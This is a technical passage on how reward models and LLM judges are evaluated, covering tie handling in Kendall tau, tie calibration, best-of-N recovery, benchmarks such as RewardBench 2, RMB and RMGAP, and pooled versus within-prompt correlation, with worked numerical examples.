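Deutsch and colleagues produced the same effect on real data by sorting Metric-X's scores into equal-width buckets. With few buckets, the average tau-b was much higher but covered fewer source texts. The problem also affected the comparison between metrics in the 2022 competition. For English to German, MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 over 773 source texts, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

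One remedy is to set every undefined tau to 0. Deutsch and colleagues object that this penalises a metric for tying responses that people also tied, or nearly tied. A narrower rule avoids part of this problem. It drops a prompt for every reward model if people tied all the responses, and records a tau of 0 if people separated some of them but the model tied them all. Half credit for every tie would also give 0 in the second case. This rule compares all reward models on the same prompts, but a model still gets no credit for tying responses with nearly equal human ratings.

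### Tie calibration

Tie-aware accuracy has a drawback of its own. A model that outputs decimals almost never ties two responses, so it gets nearly every human tie wrong, even if it scores the two responses 1.31 and 1.30. Tie calibration, also from Deutsch and colleagues, treats such small differences as ties. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, compute the absolute difference between the two model scores.
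2. Sort all the pairs in the dataset by this difference.
3. Start with a threshold of 0 and compute tie-aware accuracy.
4. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list, count every pair with a difference up to the threshold as a model tie, and compute the accuracy again.
5. After the last pair, keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

Suppose people rate five responses 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2, and the model scores them 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −0.3. The table shows the results of the search at some of the possible thresholds.

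| Threshold | C | D | H | M | B | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |

The best threshold is 0.5. It recovers all three human ties but also turns one pair that the model had ordered correctly, with scores of 1.4 and 1.2, into a tie. At a threshold of 1.7, every pair counts as a tie, so accuracy equals the share of pairs that people rated as ties.

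The search could use a measure other than tie-aware accuracy, but one that drops ties would be a bad choice. At a threshold of 0.3, both discordant pairs become ties, so C / (C + D) is already 1. The search would hide the model's mistakes instead of correcting for its lack of ties.

The next table shows how tie calibration affects five of the 18 metrics that Deutsch and colleagues compare on the English-German data, including a constant metric that ties every pair. Ranks out of 18 are in brackets.

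| Metric | Tau-b | Tau, ties as errors | Tie-aware accuracy | Tie-aware accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
| REUSE | −0.074 (18) | −0.134 (13) | 0.319 (13) | 0.534 (17) |
| Constant metric | 0 (17) | −1 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

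Without calibration, the constant metric ranks fourth, well ahead of Metric-X. Calibration moves Metric-X to first and the constant metric to last, a much more sensible order. But the constant metric still scores 0.534, so all 18 metrics lie between 0.534 and 0.605. REUSE also reaches 0.534, despite a slightly negative tau-b, because the search can always choose a threshold large enough to tie nearly every pair. A calibrated accuracy of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of human ties. On this dataset, Metric-X's score is only 15% of the way from the constant metric's score to a perfect one.

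A useful check for any measure is to apply it to a scorer that can't distinguish the responses. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a later study of translation metrics, uses three "sentinel" metrics from WMT 2024 that are each given only part of the information. One is given only the source text, so it must give every translation of a text the same score. The equivalent for reward models is a scorer given only the prompt, which should rank at or near the bottom.

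A model can also reach a high tie-aware accuracy mainly by predicting ties correctly. Deutsch and colleagues suggest computing precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. For ties, precision is B / (B + M), the share of the model's ties that people also tied, and recall is B / (B + H), the share of human ties that the model also tied. For ordered pairs, precision is C / (C + D + H) and recall is C / (C + D + M). For English to German, COMET-22 did much better on ties than on ordered pairs at almost every threshold, probably because so many translations were free of errors. On Chinese-English data, the ties that calibration introduced into Metric-X's scores were mostly between high-scoring translations.

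### Limits of the fitted threshold

Tie calibration fits the threshold to the same human ratings that it then uses to score the model. This probably inflates the accuracy very little when a single threshold is fitted to over 100,000 pairs, but it could inflate it more with only a few dozen prompts. Fitting a separate threshold for each prompt would make the result almost meaningless. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), which applies tie calibration outside translation, fits one threshold per metric across all its tasks. If each task had its own threshold, then on a task where people tied every pair, the threshold could cover the metric's whole range and every pair would count as correct.

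Fitting the threshold on other data avoids this circularity but doesn't always work. Deutsch and colleagues tried it with the metric BLEURT-20 on WMT data from 2021 and 2022. For English to German, the best thresholds differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the thresholds did not transfer. The best threshold in 2021 was close to 0, probably because people rated only 23% of pairs as ties that year, compared with 41% in 2022. The threshold thus depends on how often people give ties as well as on the model. Deutsch and colleagues still defend fitting it on the test set, since every metric gets the same advantage. That is reasonable for ranking metrics on one dataset, but it doesn't give developers a threshold they can use on new responses. A fairer test of such a threshold is to fit it on half of the prompts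 and score the model on the other half, provided both halves resemble the prompts in use.

The threshold also assumes that a given difference means the same thing everywhere on the model's scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change. The resulting ties also do not form a ranking. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the second ties with both of the others, but the third still beats the first. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer, and rely on their experiments and on its resistance to the known problems.

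### How reward-model benchmarks treat ties

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built partly from Chatbot Arena votes, leaves out votes for a tie when it computes accuracy. Its accuracy on votes therefore can't show whether a reward model gives very different scores to two equally good responses. In its second dataset, which labels responses right or wrong, it removes prompts where all the responses are right or all are wrong. This removal depends on the labels, so unlike with undefined values, a reward model's scores can't cause hard prompts to be left out.

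RewardBench 2 tests ties directly. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score for this Ties subset combines two conditions with fixed weights:

- Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
- The margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

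Suppose a reward model scores red 2.4, green 2.1, blue 1.9 and the wrong answer pink 0.8. The margin between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is 1.1. The correct answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model meets both conditions. If it scored red 4.0 and the rest the same, the correct answers would differ by up to 2.1, and the model would fail the second condition. A policy trained with those scores would gain more by always answering "red" than by avoiding "pink". Pairwise accuracy with the human ties dropped would be 1 in both cases.

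This test needs no fitted threshold, and multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 would not change the result, but it requires prompts with clearly right and wrong answers. The second condition also tends to be harder to meet when a prompt has more correct answers, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is usually larger among seven answers than among three.

Models with similar averages on RewardBench 2 can have different scores on its Ties subset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an LLM judge, averages 75.4 and scores 67.2 on Ties, while a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averages 76.1 and scores 88.3 on Ties. Training data also affects Ties scores. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both.

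### Which rule to use

For best-of-N selection, the metric should exclude pairs that people tied, since either choice is equally good, and give half credit for the model's ties. Half credit assumes that the system breaks ties at random. If it always keeps the earlier response, that response should be the one scored. Son and colleagues use half credit when they measure how often a correct solution outscores a wrong one. RewardBench 2 extends this to four responses, giving a judge a half, a third or a quarter of a point when the correct response ties for first with one, two or three others.

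Dropping the model's ties makes sense when something else will decide those pairs, for instance when a developer uses an LLM judge to label clear cases and sends the rest to human raters. The share of tied pairs should then be reported with the accuracy. In the example with 60% ties, the judge's labels have an accuracy of 0.70 but cover only 40% of the pairs. Counting ties as errors gives 28%, which is the share of all the human preferences that the judge can recover by itself.

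When a reward model will be used to train a policy, giving different scores to equally good responses can do harm, so the evaluation should include pairs that people rated as ties. A prompt set like the Ties subset tests for this most directly because it takes the size of the score differences into account. Calibrated tie-aware accuracy is better suited to comparing LLM judges with reward models that output decimals, if the human ties are reliable and the report also gives the accuracy of a model that scores every response the same. Tau-b remains useful for comparison with older results, as long as every model's average covers the same prompts.

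## Measuring how well the model picks the best of N responses

A direct test of best-of-N selection carries out the selection on responses that people have already rated:

1. Collect N responses to a prompt and have people rate all of them. Every reward model under test chooses from these same N.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Take the response with the highest model score. If several tie for it, choose one of them at random.
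4. Compare the human rating of the chosen response with the ratings of the others.

### Top-1 accuracy and recovery

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model picks the response that people rated best. A random pick is right 1/N of the time, which is 25% with four responses and about 3% with 32. If two responses tie for the best rating, picking either one counts as correct, and the chance level for that prompt doubles.

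Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement the pick achieves:

recovery = (human score of the pick − average human score) / (best human score − average human score)

A random pick's human score is, on average, the mean score of the N responses, so random selection has an average recovery of 0 and perfect selection has a recovery of 1. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same baseline to compare ways of choosing which response pairs to label. It trains reward models on the labelled pairs, has each model pick one of eight responses, and subtracts the mean score of the eight from the score of the pick. But its scores come from two other reward models instead of human raters, and it doesn't divide the difference by the best possible gain.

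Suppose people rate four responses 1.00, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.5625, so the largest possible gain is 0.4375.

| Pick | Human score | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.95 | 0 | 0.89 |
| c | 0.20 | 0 | −0.83 |
| d | 0.10 | 0 | −1.06 |

Top-1 accuracy is 0 whether the model picks b or d, although b is almost as good as a, and d is much worse than a random choice. If the model gives a and d the same highest score, each is picked half the time, so the expected top-1 accuracy is 0.5 and the expected recovery is −0.03.

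Recovery is the better metric when people have graded the responses and a near-best response is nearly as useful as the best one, as with rewritten emails. It assumes that equal differences in grade reflect equal differences in usefulness. Top-1 accuracy requires only knowing which response is best, so it also works with rankings and with labels that mark a single winner. It suits tasks where the second-best response is worthless, such as a calculation with one right answer.

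When each response is either right (1) or wrong (0), the two metrics give the same information. If a share p of the responses to each prompt is right, recovery equals (top-1 accuracy − p)/(1 − p). For example, if one response in four is right, a top-1 accuracy of 0.70 corresponds to a recovery of 0.60.

Averaging recovery over prompts can mislead because the denominator can be tiny. Suppose the model picks b in the example above, and on a second prompt, with human scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, it picks one of the 0.50s. Its recovery on the second prompt is −0.33, which pulls the mean of the two down to 0.28, even though that pick scored only 0.02 below the best response. Dividing the sum of the actual gains by the sum of the possible gains gives 0.3825/0.4525, or 0.85, which describes the outcome much better. This method also works when some prompts have responses that people rated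 equally, since those prompts add nothing to either sum.

### From pairwise accuracy to recovery

If human and model scores are jointly normal, pairwise accuracy determines recovery. Measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. The human score h of a response with model score m is then

h = r × m + noise

where the noise averages 0 and is independent of m. Selection keeps the response with the largest m. Call the expected largest value among N standard normal draws e(N). The pick's model score is e(N) on average, and since selecting on m doesn't favour any particular noise, its human score averages r × e(N). Perfect selection would take the largest h, which averages e(N), and a random pick averages 0. So

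recovery = r × e(N) / e(N) = r

N cancels out, so the recovery is the same whether the model chooses from two responses or 200. Reversing the arcsine formula for accuracy gives

recovery = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

| Pairwise accuracy | Recovery, any N | Top-1 accuracy, N = 2 | Top-1 accuracy, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

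A model with a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 (r = 0.59) achieves more than half of the possible gain from best-of-N selection. As N rises, top-1 accuracy falls because more responses compete for first place, but the gain grows. The expected maximum e(N) is 1.03 for four responses, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32, so this model's pick beats a random response by an average of 0.61, 1.04 and 1.22 standard deviations of human score.

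### When pairwise accuracy predicts recovery badly

Ties are the simplest reason pairwise accuracy can fail to predict best-of-N recovery. An LLM judge might give 10 to the better half of the policy's responses and 5 to the rest, without mistakes. Half of all pairs are then tied, so pairwise accuracy is 1 if ties are dropped and 0.75 if they get half credit, and the formula predicts a recovery of 1 or 0.71. If human scores are normally distributed, actual recovery is 0.71 with two responses, 0.68 with four, 0.45 with 16 and 0.39 with 32. It falls because several responses usually score 10 when N is larger, and the judge picks among them at random.

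The formula also fails when the model's errors are concentrated among the responses it scores highest. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses contain a flaw, perhaps an invented citation, that makes people rate them worst but the model score them highest. The model orders everything else perfectly. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so pairwise accuracy is 0.96 and the predicted recovery is 0.99. But the model picks a flawed response whenever the N responses include one, which happens on 8% of prompts with four responses, 28% with 16 and 48% with 32.

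Errors among low-scored responses have little effect on best-of-N selection. A model that orders the worse half of the responses at random but orders all other pairs correctly has a pairwise accuracy of only 0.875. It still almost always picks the best of 16 randomly drawn responses.

Another problem is heavy tails, where a few responses account for most of the differences in quality. Suppose one response in 20 solves a hard problem and people rate it 1.00, while failures get 0.00 to 0.05 depending on how well they are written. A reward model ranks the failures perfectly but scores each solution as if it were a random failure. Its pairwise accuracy is about 0.95, because few pairs contain a solution. With 20 responses per prompt, 64% of prompts have at least one solution, but the model picks one for only about 5% of prompts. Its recovery is about 0.04, where the formula predicts 0.99. Rare,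 very large errors in the model's scores have a similar effect, because the highest of many scores then tends to contain one of those errors.

In all these examples, pairwise accuracy stays the same as N grows, but the selection depends on an ever smaller group of top-scored responses. Comparing two responses per prompt gives very little information about that group, so developers should measure recovery at the N they plan to use.

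Evaluators can compute best-of-N results for smaller N from the same ratings. If R responses to a prompt have distinct model scores, the one ranked k-th from the top is the model's pick from a random subset of n responses with probability C(R − k, n − 1)/C(R, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the human scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected human score of the pick for every n up to R. If this expected score rises and then falls as n grows, larger samples have begun to make the picks worse.

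### How pairwise errors limit best-of-N in theory

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study the worst case. They fix a prompt and give a selection method only independent samples from the policy and the reward model's scores for them. They measure the reward model's error, ε, on random pairs of the policy's own responses. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair tied in only one of the two sets of scores counts as 1/2, so without ties ε is 1 minus pairwise accuracy.

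Their measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh response from the policy, with ties counting half. They compare it with the win rate of some better language model, the comparator. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at most

N × ε × log(1/ε) + E(M), with M = N / log(1/ε)

E(M) is the amount by which the comparator's probabilities exceed M times the policy's, added up over all responses. It is 0 if no response is more than M times as likely under the comparator as under the policy. This term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the responses to which the comparator gives high probability.

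The first term grows with N because selection can favor responses that the model scores wrongly. A response is at most N times as likely to be the best-of-N pick as to be drawn from the policy once. If the model scores 2% of the policy's responses wrongly, those responses could make up as much as 64% of the picks when N is 32. In the earlier example, flawed responses made up 48% of the picks.

Sriraman and Block also prove that any method that works from samples and scores will, in some cases, fall short by about the smallest value of M × ε + E(M) over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so it is optimal in that sense. Earlier work by others had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured the reward model by squared error and success by the average true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is a poor fit here because it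 depends on the scale of the model's scores, which doesn't affect which response is selected.

The result is less useful in practice than the word "optimal" suggests. At a pairwise accuracy of 0.80, ε is 0.2, and the first term already exceeds 1 with four responses, even leaving out the unknown constant. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that accuracy. Selection may still work well, as it does with normally distributed scores, but pairwise accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it.

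A high win rate is also a weaker result than high recovery. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't ensure a small loss in average true reward. For example, with 20 responses, the pick of the model that couldn't recognise solutions beats a random response about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for a perfect selector, because a well-written failure beats most other failures. Yet the model's recovery was 0.04, so the win rate would badly mislead a developer who needs solved problems.

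Plain best-of-N needs the right N, which depends on an error rate that developers can only estimate. Sriraman and Block therefore propose picking at random from the N/M responses with the highest scores. With N = 100 and M = 10, this means picking from the top ten. If 2% of responses have the flaw described earlier, about two of those ten are flawed on average, so the method fails about 20% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring response would fail 87% of the time. The guarantee for this variant doesn't worsen as N grows, but developers still have to choose M.

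### RewardBench 2: one correct response against three wrong ones

Most published tests of selection use small, fixed sets of responses. In RewardBench 2, every item outside the Ties subset has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of items where the reward model scores the correct response highest. Random scoring would get 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower chance level leaves a wider range between random and strong scorers.

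About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users of chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked them against 20 common benchmarks for overlap. They built the correct and incorrect responses differently in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | How the labels were checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
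| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tests the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Properly declines a request | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check of half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual prompt, while the others answer altered versions of it | A manual check of the method, not of every item |

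For precise instruction following, all four responses come from the same language model. Otherwise a reward model might have to compare a poor response that obeys the constraint with an excellent one that breaks it, with no clear rule about which is better. Requiring two judges to agree removed around 30% of the factuality items, probably including some of the hardest to judge.

The correct response to a safety item always declines, at least in part, and the three incorrect ones comply, so a reward model that simply favoured refusals would score very well. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for faulty benchmark items, describes one where favouring refusals earns undeserved credit. The response labelled correct refuses on copyright grounds to write an episode of *Game of Thrones*, while a rejected one offers a short fan-fiction outline. The audit flagged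 six safety items, fewer than in any other domain it reviewed. These make up only 1.3% of the subset, but that is a sizeable share compared with the 4% or so that the best reward models get wrong.

The next table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for five of the models in the 2025 paper. The average is unweighted and also includes the Ties subset.

| Model | Safety | Focus | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Average |
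|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (LLM judge) | 90.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 77.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 87.3 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 65.2 | 39.7 | 72.3 |

The first four averages lie within a point of each other, but the models are quite different. QRM-Gemma-2-27B has a recovery of 0.94 on safety but only 0.16 on precise instructions, where it does little better than a random pick. With 160 precise-instruction prompts, a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the gap between 37.2 and 41.9 may well be noise. Gemini's 55.3 is too far above both scores to dismiss the difference as noise. Because the domains count equally in the average, each precise-instruction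 prompt has about three times the weight of a Focus prompt.

Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The new format explains only part of the drop. Each item contains three pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, so a model that orders 95% of such pairs properly makes an average of 0.15 errors per item. It can therefore fail at most 15% of items, which means it scores at least 85%. A fall from 95% to 75% must come partly from harder material.

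These scores date from June 2025, although Malik and colleagues formally published the benchmark at a conference in 2026. Newer reward models have since averaged above 80, so the table is not a current leaderboard. A Stanford University database has results from 188 models on 1,824 of the benchmark's items and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

Newer results are not always comparable, because papers differ in how the model chooses a response and how its choices are scored. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each LLM judge, one asking it to pick from all four responses and one asking it to grade each separately, and reported the better result. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three comparisons and counts the item as correct only if the model gets all three right. A judge that guessed each comparison independently would get 12.5% of items right, compared with 25% for picking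 one of four responses at random. *VERA* (2026) scores the Ties subset by a different rule and warns that neither this score nor the average is comparable with the published ones.

*VERA* further trains LLM judges built on Qwen3 models, using judgements that don't target safety. The 8B judge's safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, though the judge improved on the other five subsets.

### RMB and RMGAP: one winner against a list of losers

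Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) include both pairs and best-of-N lists in their benchmark, *RMB*. They collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 grade each from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. Each list contains a winner and at least two losers with lower grades. Other responses to the same prompt may have higher grades than the winner, so one prompt can supply several lists. There are 2,109 lists for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness. On a sample of pairs, GPT-4's preferences matched those of human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

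A model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser. Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring response, so the model fails if even one loser scores higher than the winner, however many other pairs it gets right. The order of the losers doesn't matter. *DeepResearch RewardBench* also reports a stricter measure, which requires the complete order to be right. One 7B reward model in its results picked the best of four research reports 51.5% of the time but ordered all four correctly only 24.2% of the time.

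The best-of-N score falls further below pairwise accuracy when the errors are spread over more items. With three losers per item and a pairwise accuracy of 0.70, the model gets an average of 0.9 pairs per item wrong. If every failed item has all three pairs wrong, 30% of items fail. If every failed item has only one pair wrong, 90% fail. With three losers, a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 is therefore consistent with any best-of-N score between 10% and 70%.

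On average, models in RMB score 17.5 points lower on the best-of-N lists than on the pairs, but the drop varies widely. On harmlessness, InternLM2-20B-Reward, which scores each response separately, has a pairwise accuracy of 0.670 and a best-of-N accuracy of 0.499. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM judge that compares two responses at a time, has a similar pairwise accuracy of 0.661 but a best-of-N accuracy of 0.299.

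The method of comparison probably explains part of this difference. When a model gives every response one score, an unusually high score for the winner puts it above all the losers, so correct comparisons cluster on the same items. When a model judges each pair separately, its errors can be independent. If Gemini's were, its pairwise accuracy of 0.661 would give it a 0.661³, or 0.29, chance of ranking the winner above all three losers. Zhou and colleagues also mention that LLM judges sometimes give neutral answers to harmful prompts because of their safety policies, which would lower both scores.

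*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses, written by language models in different styles. For each response, a language model then writes a prompt that the response suits better than the other three do. One item, about armed robbery, pairs a terse, formal response with a request for a legal definition, and a longer, casual one with a request for a talk to teenagers.

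Each response is the right choice for its own prompt and a wrong choice for the other three, so a model that always ranks the four the same way gets 50% of pairs and 25% of items right. Preferring long or formal responses regardless of the prompt therefore doesn't raise a model's score, which is an advantage over the safety items in RewardBench 2. The main weakness is that language models also wrote the prompts, which determine the labels, and humans checked 20% of the items.

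The next table gives results for four of the 24 set-ups tested. One uses Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier, which means that a response's score is the log probability the model assigns to particular words.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy, % | Best-of-N accuracy, % | Same ranking for all paraphrases, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
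| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |

Zhou and Li conclude from the best scores that current reward models can't reliably pick the best of several responses. A model that fails half the items is unreliable, but the drop from 70% pairwise accuracy to 49% best-of-N accuracy doesn't show that selection is a separate weakness. Much of the drop comes from chance accuracy falling from 50% to 25%. Three independent comparisons, each with 69.97% accuracy, would give a best-of-N accuracy of only 34%. If both measures use the same pairs, the first model gets about 1.8 of the three pairs wrong on average in each item it fails, so its errors cluster strongly in the same items.

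The last column shows the share of items on which the ranking of all four responses stays the same when the prompt is reworded in two ways. The first two models differ greatly on this measure, although their accuracies are nearly equal. A changed ranking doesn't always change which response is picked, but best-of-N selection with the larger model may well depend more on the user's wording.

In RMGAP, Qwen2.5-7B scores below chance when it grades each response separately. It gets 43.8% of pairs and 20.0% of items right, and only 33.0% and 11.2% on writing prompts. Ties probably explain this, because both metrics count every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random would raise its scores.

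## Combining prompts: pooled and within-prompt correlation

Most tests of a reward model cover hundreds or thousands of prompts, so evaluators have to reduce many rows of scores to one figure. Suppose the table of scores has one row for each prompt and one column for each system, meaning a language model or a particular set-up of one. There are four common ways to compute a correlation from it:

- **Pooled:** put all responses to all prompts in one list and compute one correlation.
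- **Averaged over prompts:** compute a correlation for each row, then average the results.
- **Averaged over systems:** compute a correlation for each column, then average the results.
- **Between system averages:** average each column's human scores and its model scores, then compute one correlation over the systems.

Papers use conflicting names for these methods. Gao and colleagues call them global, input-level, item-level and system-level correlation, in that order. Deutsch and colleagues call the first three no-grouping, group-by-item and group-by-system. An "item" correlation therefore covers one system's responses in Gao's paper and one prompt's responses in Deutsch's. In translation research, "segment-level correlation" can mean any of the first three.

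The right method depends on which responses the model will have to compare in use.

| Use | What the model has to compare | Matching method |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Responses to the same prompt | Averaged over prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Responses to the same prompt, including the size of the differences | Within prompts, with Pearson's r |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts | Any two responses | Pooled |
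| Finding one chatbot's worst answers for review | One system's responses to different prompts | Averaged over systems |
| Ranking language models | Average quality of each system | Between system averages |

If all the responses are samples from a single policy, the columns have no meaning and only the first two methods apply.

### Three prompts with the order reversed

In the invented example below, three systems answer three prompts. Each cell gives the human score, then the reward model's score. The reward model's scores are in the right range for each prompt, but they rank the responses within each prompt in the reverse of the human order.

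| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 7 |

The nine responses form 36 pairs. The model correctly orders all 27 pairs whose responses answer different prompts. The other nine pairs are discordant, so pooled tau is (27 − 9)/36, or 0.5. For rho, the rank differences in each row are 2, 0 and 2, so the squared differences add up to 24 and pooled rho is 1 − 6 × 24/(9 × 80), or 0.8.

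| Method | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Averaged over prompts | −1 | −1 |
| Averaged over systems | 1 | 1 |
| Between system averages | −1 | −1 |

Best-of-N selection with this model always keeps system A's response, which people rated worst. The model also ranks the three systems in reverse order. But a developer who used it to keep the best third of all nine responses would keep the three that people rated highest, because those all answer prompt 3.

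Pooling can also hide a model's ability to rank responses correctly within each prompt. Suppose another model orders every row correctly but scores the answers to prompt 1 from 7 to 9 and those to prompt 3 from 1 to 3. Its pooled rho is −0.8, yet it always selects the best response. Reward models trained on preference pairs could have this problem in a milder form, because their training loss doesn't determine each prompt's zero point.

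As the number of prompts grows, pairs of responses to the same prompt become a tiny share of all pairs. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, there are 4,000 responses and 7,998,000 pairs, of which 6,000, or 0.075%, lie within a prompt. If the model's order for all the other pairs stayed the same, ordering all 6,000 incorrectly instead of correctly would lower pooled tau by 0.0015.

### Splitting the correlation into two parts

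For Pearson's r, we can compute exactly how much of the pooled figure comes from differences between prompts. Write each score as the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero within each prompt, so if every prompt has the same number of responses,

variance = variance of the prompt averages + average squared deviation

covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average product of the human and model deviations

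In the three-prompt example, the human scores and the model scores each have a variance of 6 between prompts and 0.67 within them. Their covariance is 6 between prompts and −0.67 within them. Pooled r is therefore 5.33/6.67, or 0.8.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a general formula:

pooled r = √(B_h × B_m) × r_between + √(W_h × W_m) × r_within

B_h and B_m are the shares of the variance in human and model scores that lie between prompts, and W_h and W_m are the shares within prompts. r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. In the example, 90% of each variance lies between prompts, so pooled r is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

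If some prompts get much higher ratings than others, r_within has little effect on the pooled correlation. Landesberg sketches a proof that any pooled r between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery (the share of the possible gain that selection achieves) from 0 to 1. The argument relies on changing how much of the variance lies between prompts.

When each prompt has only a few responses, noise in the prompt averages inflates the between-prompt share of the variance. With four responses per prompt, about 25% of the variance would appear to lie between prompts even if every prompt had the same true average.

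### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had five responses:

- two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions
- one from the same model with different instructions
- one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters
- one that was deliberately bad.

The main analysis leaves out the bad response. An LLM judge scored each of the other four from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels between 0 and 1.

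| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled r | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt r | 0.27 |
| Pairs that the judge tied | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

When used for selection, the judge achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over a random choice, despite a pooled r of 0.47. Its top-1 accuracy was less than seven percentage points above the 25% expected from random picks.

About 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts. Putting these shares into the formula gives an r_between of about 0.53. Agreement between prompts then contributes 0.41 to the pooled r, and agreement within prompts only 0.06. With the same shares and r_between, the pooled r would still be 0.41 if the judge's scores had no correlation with the labels within prompts, and only 0.63 if that correlation were perfect.

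Ties made selection worse. If scores were normally distributed without ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt r, or 27%. Actual recovery was lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties, extreme values and uneven noise. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and in 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, two or more responses tied for the highest score. The larger problem was how often the judge gave several responses to a prompt the same score. A 20-level scale alone need not do this much harm, since rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in a simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

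#### Where the labels came from

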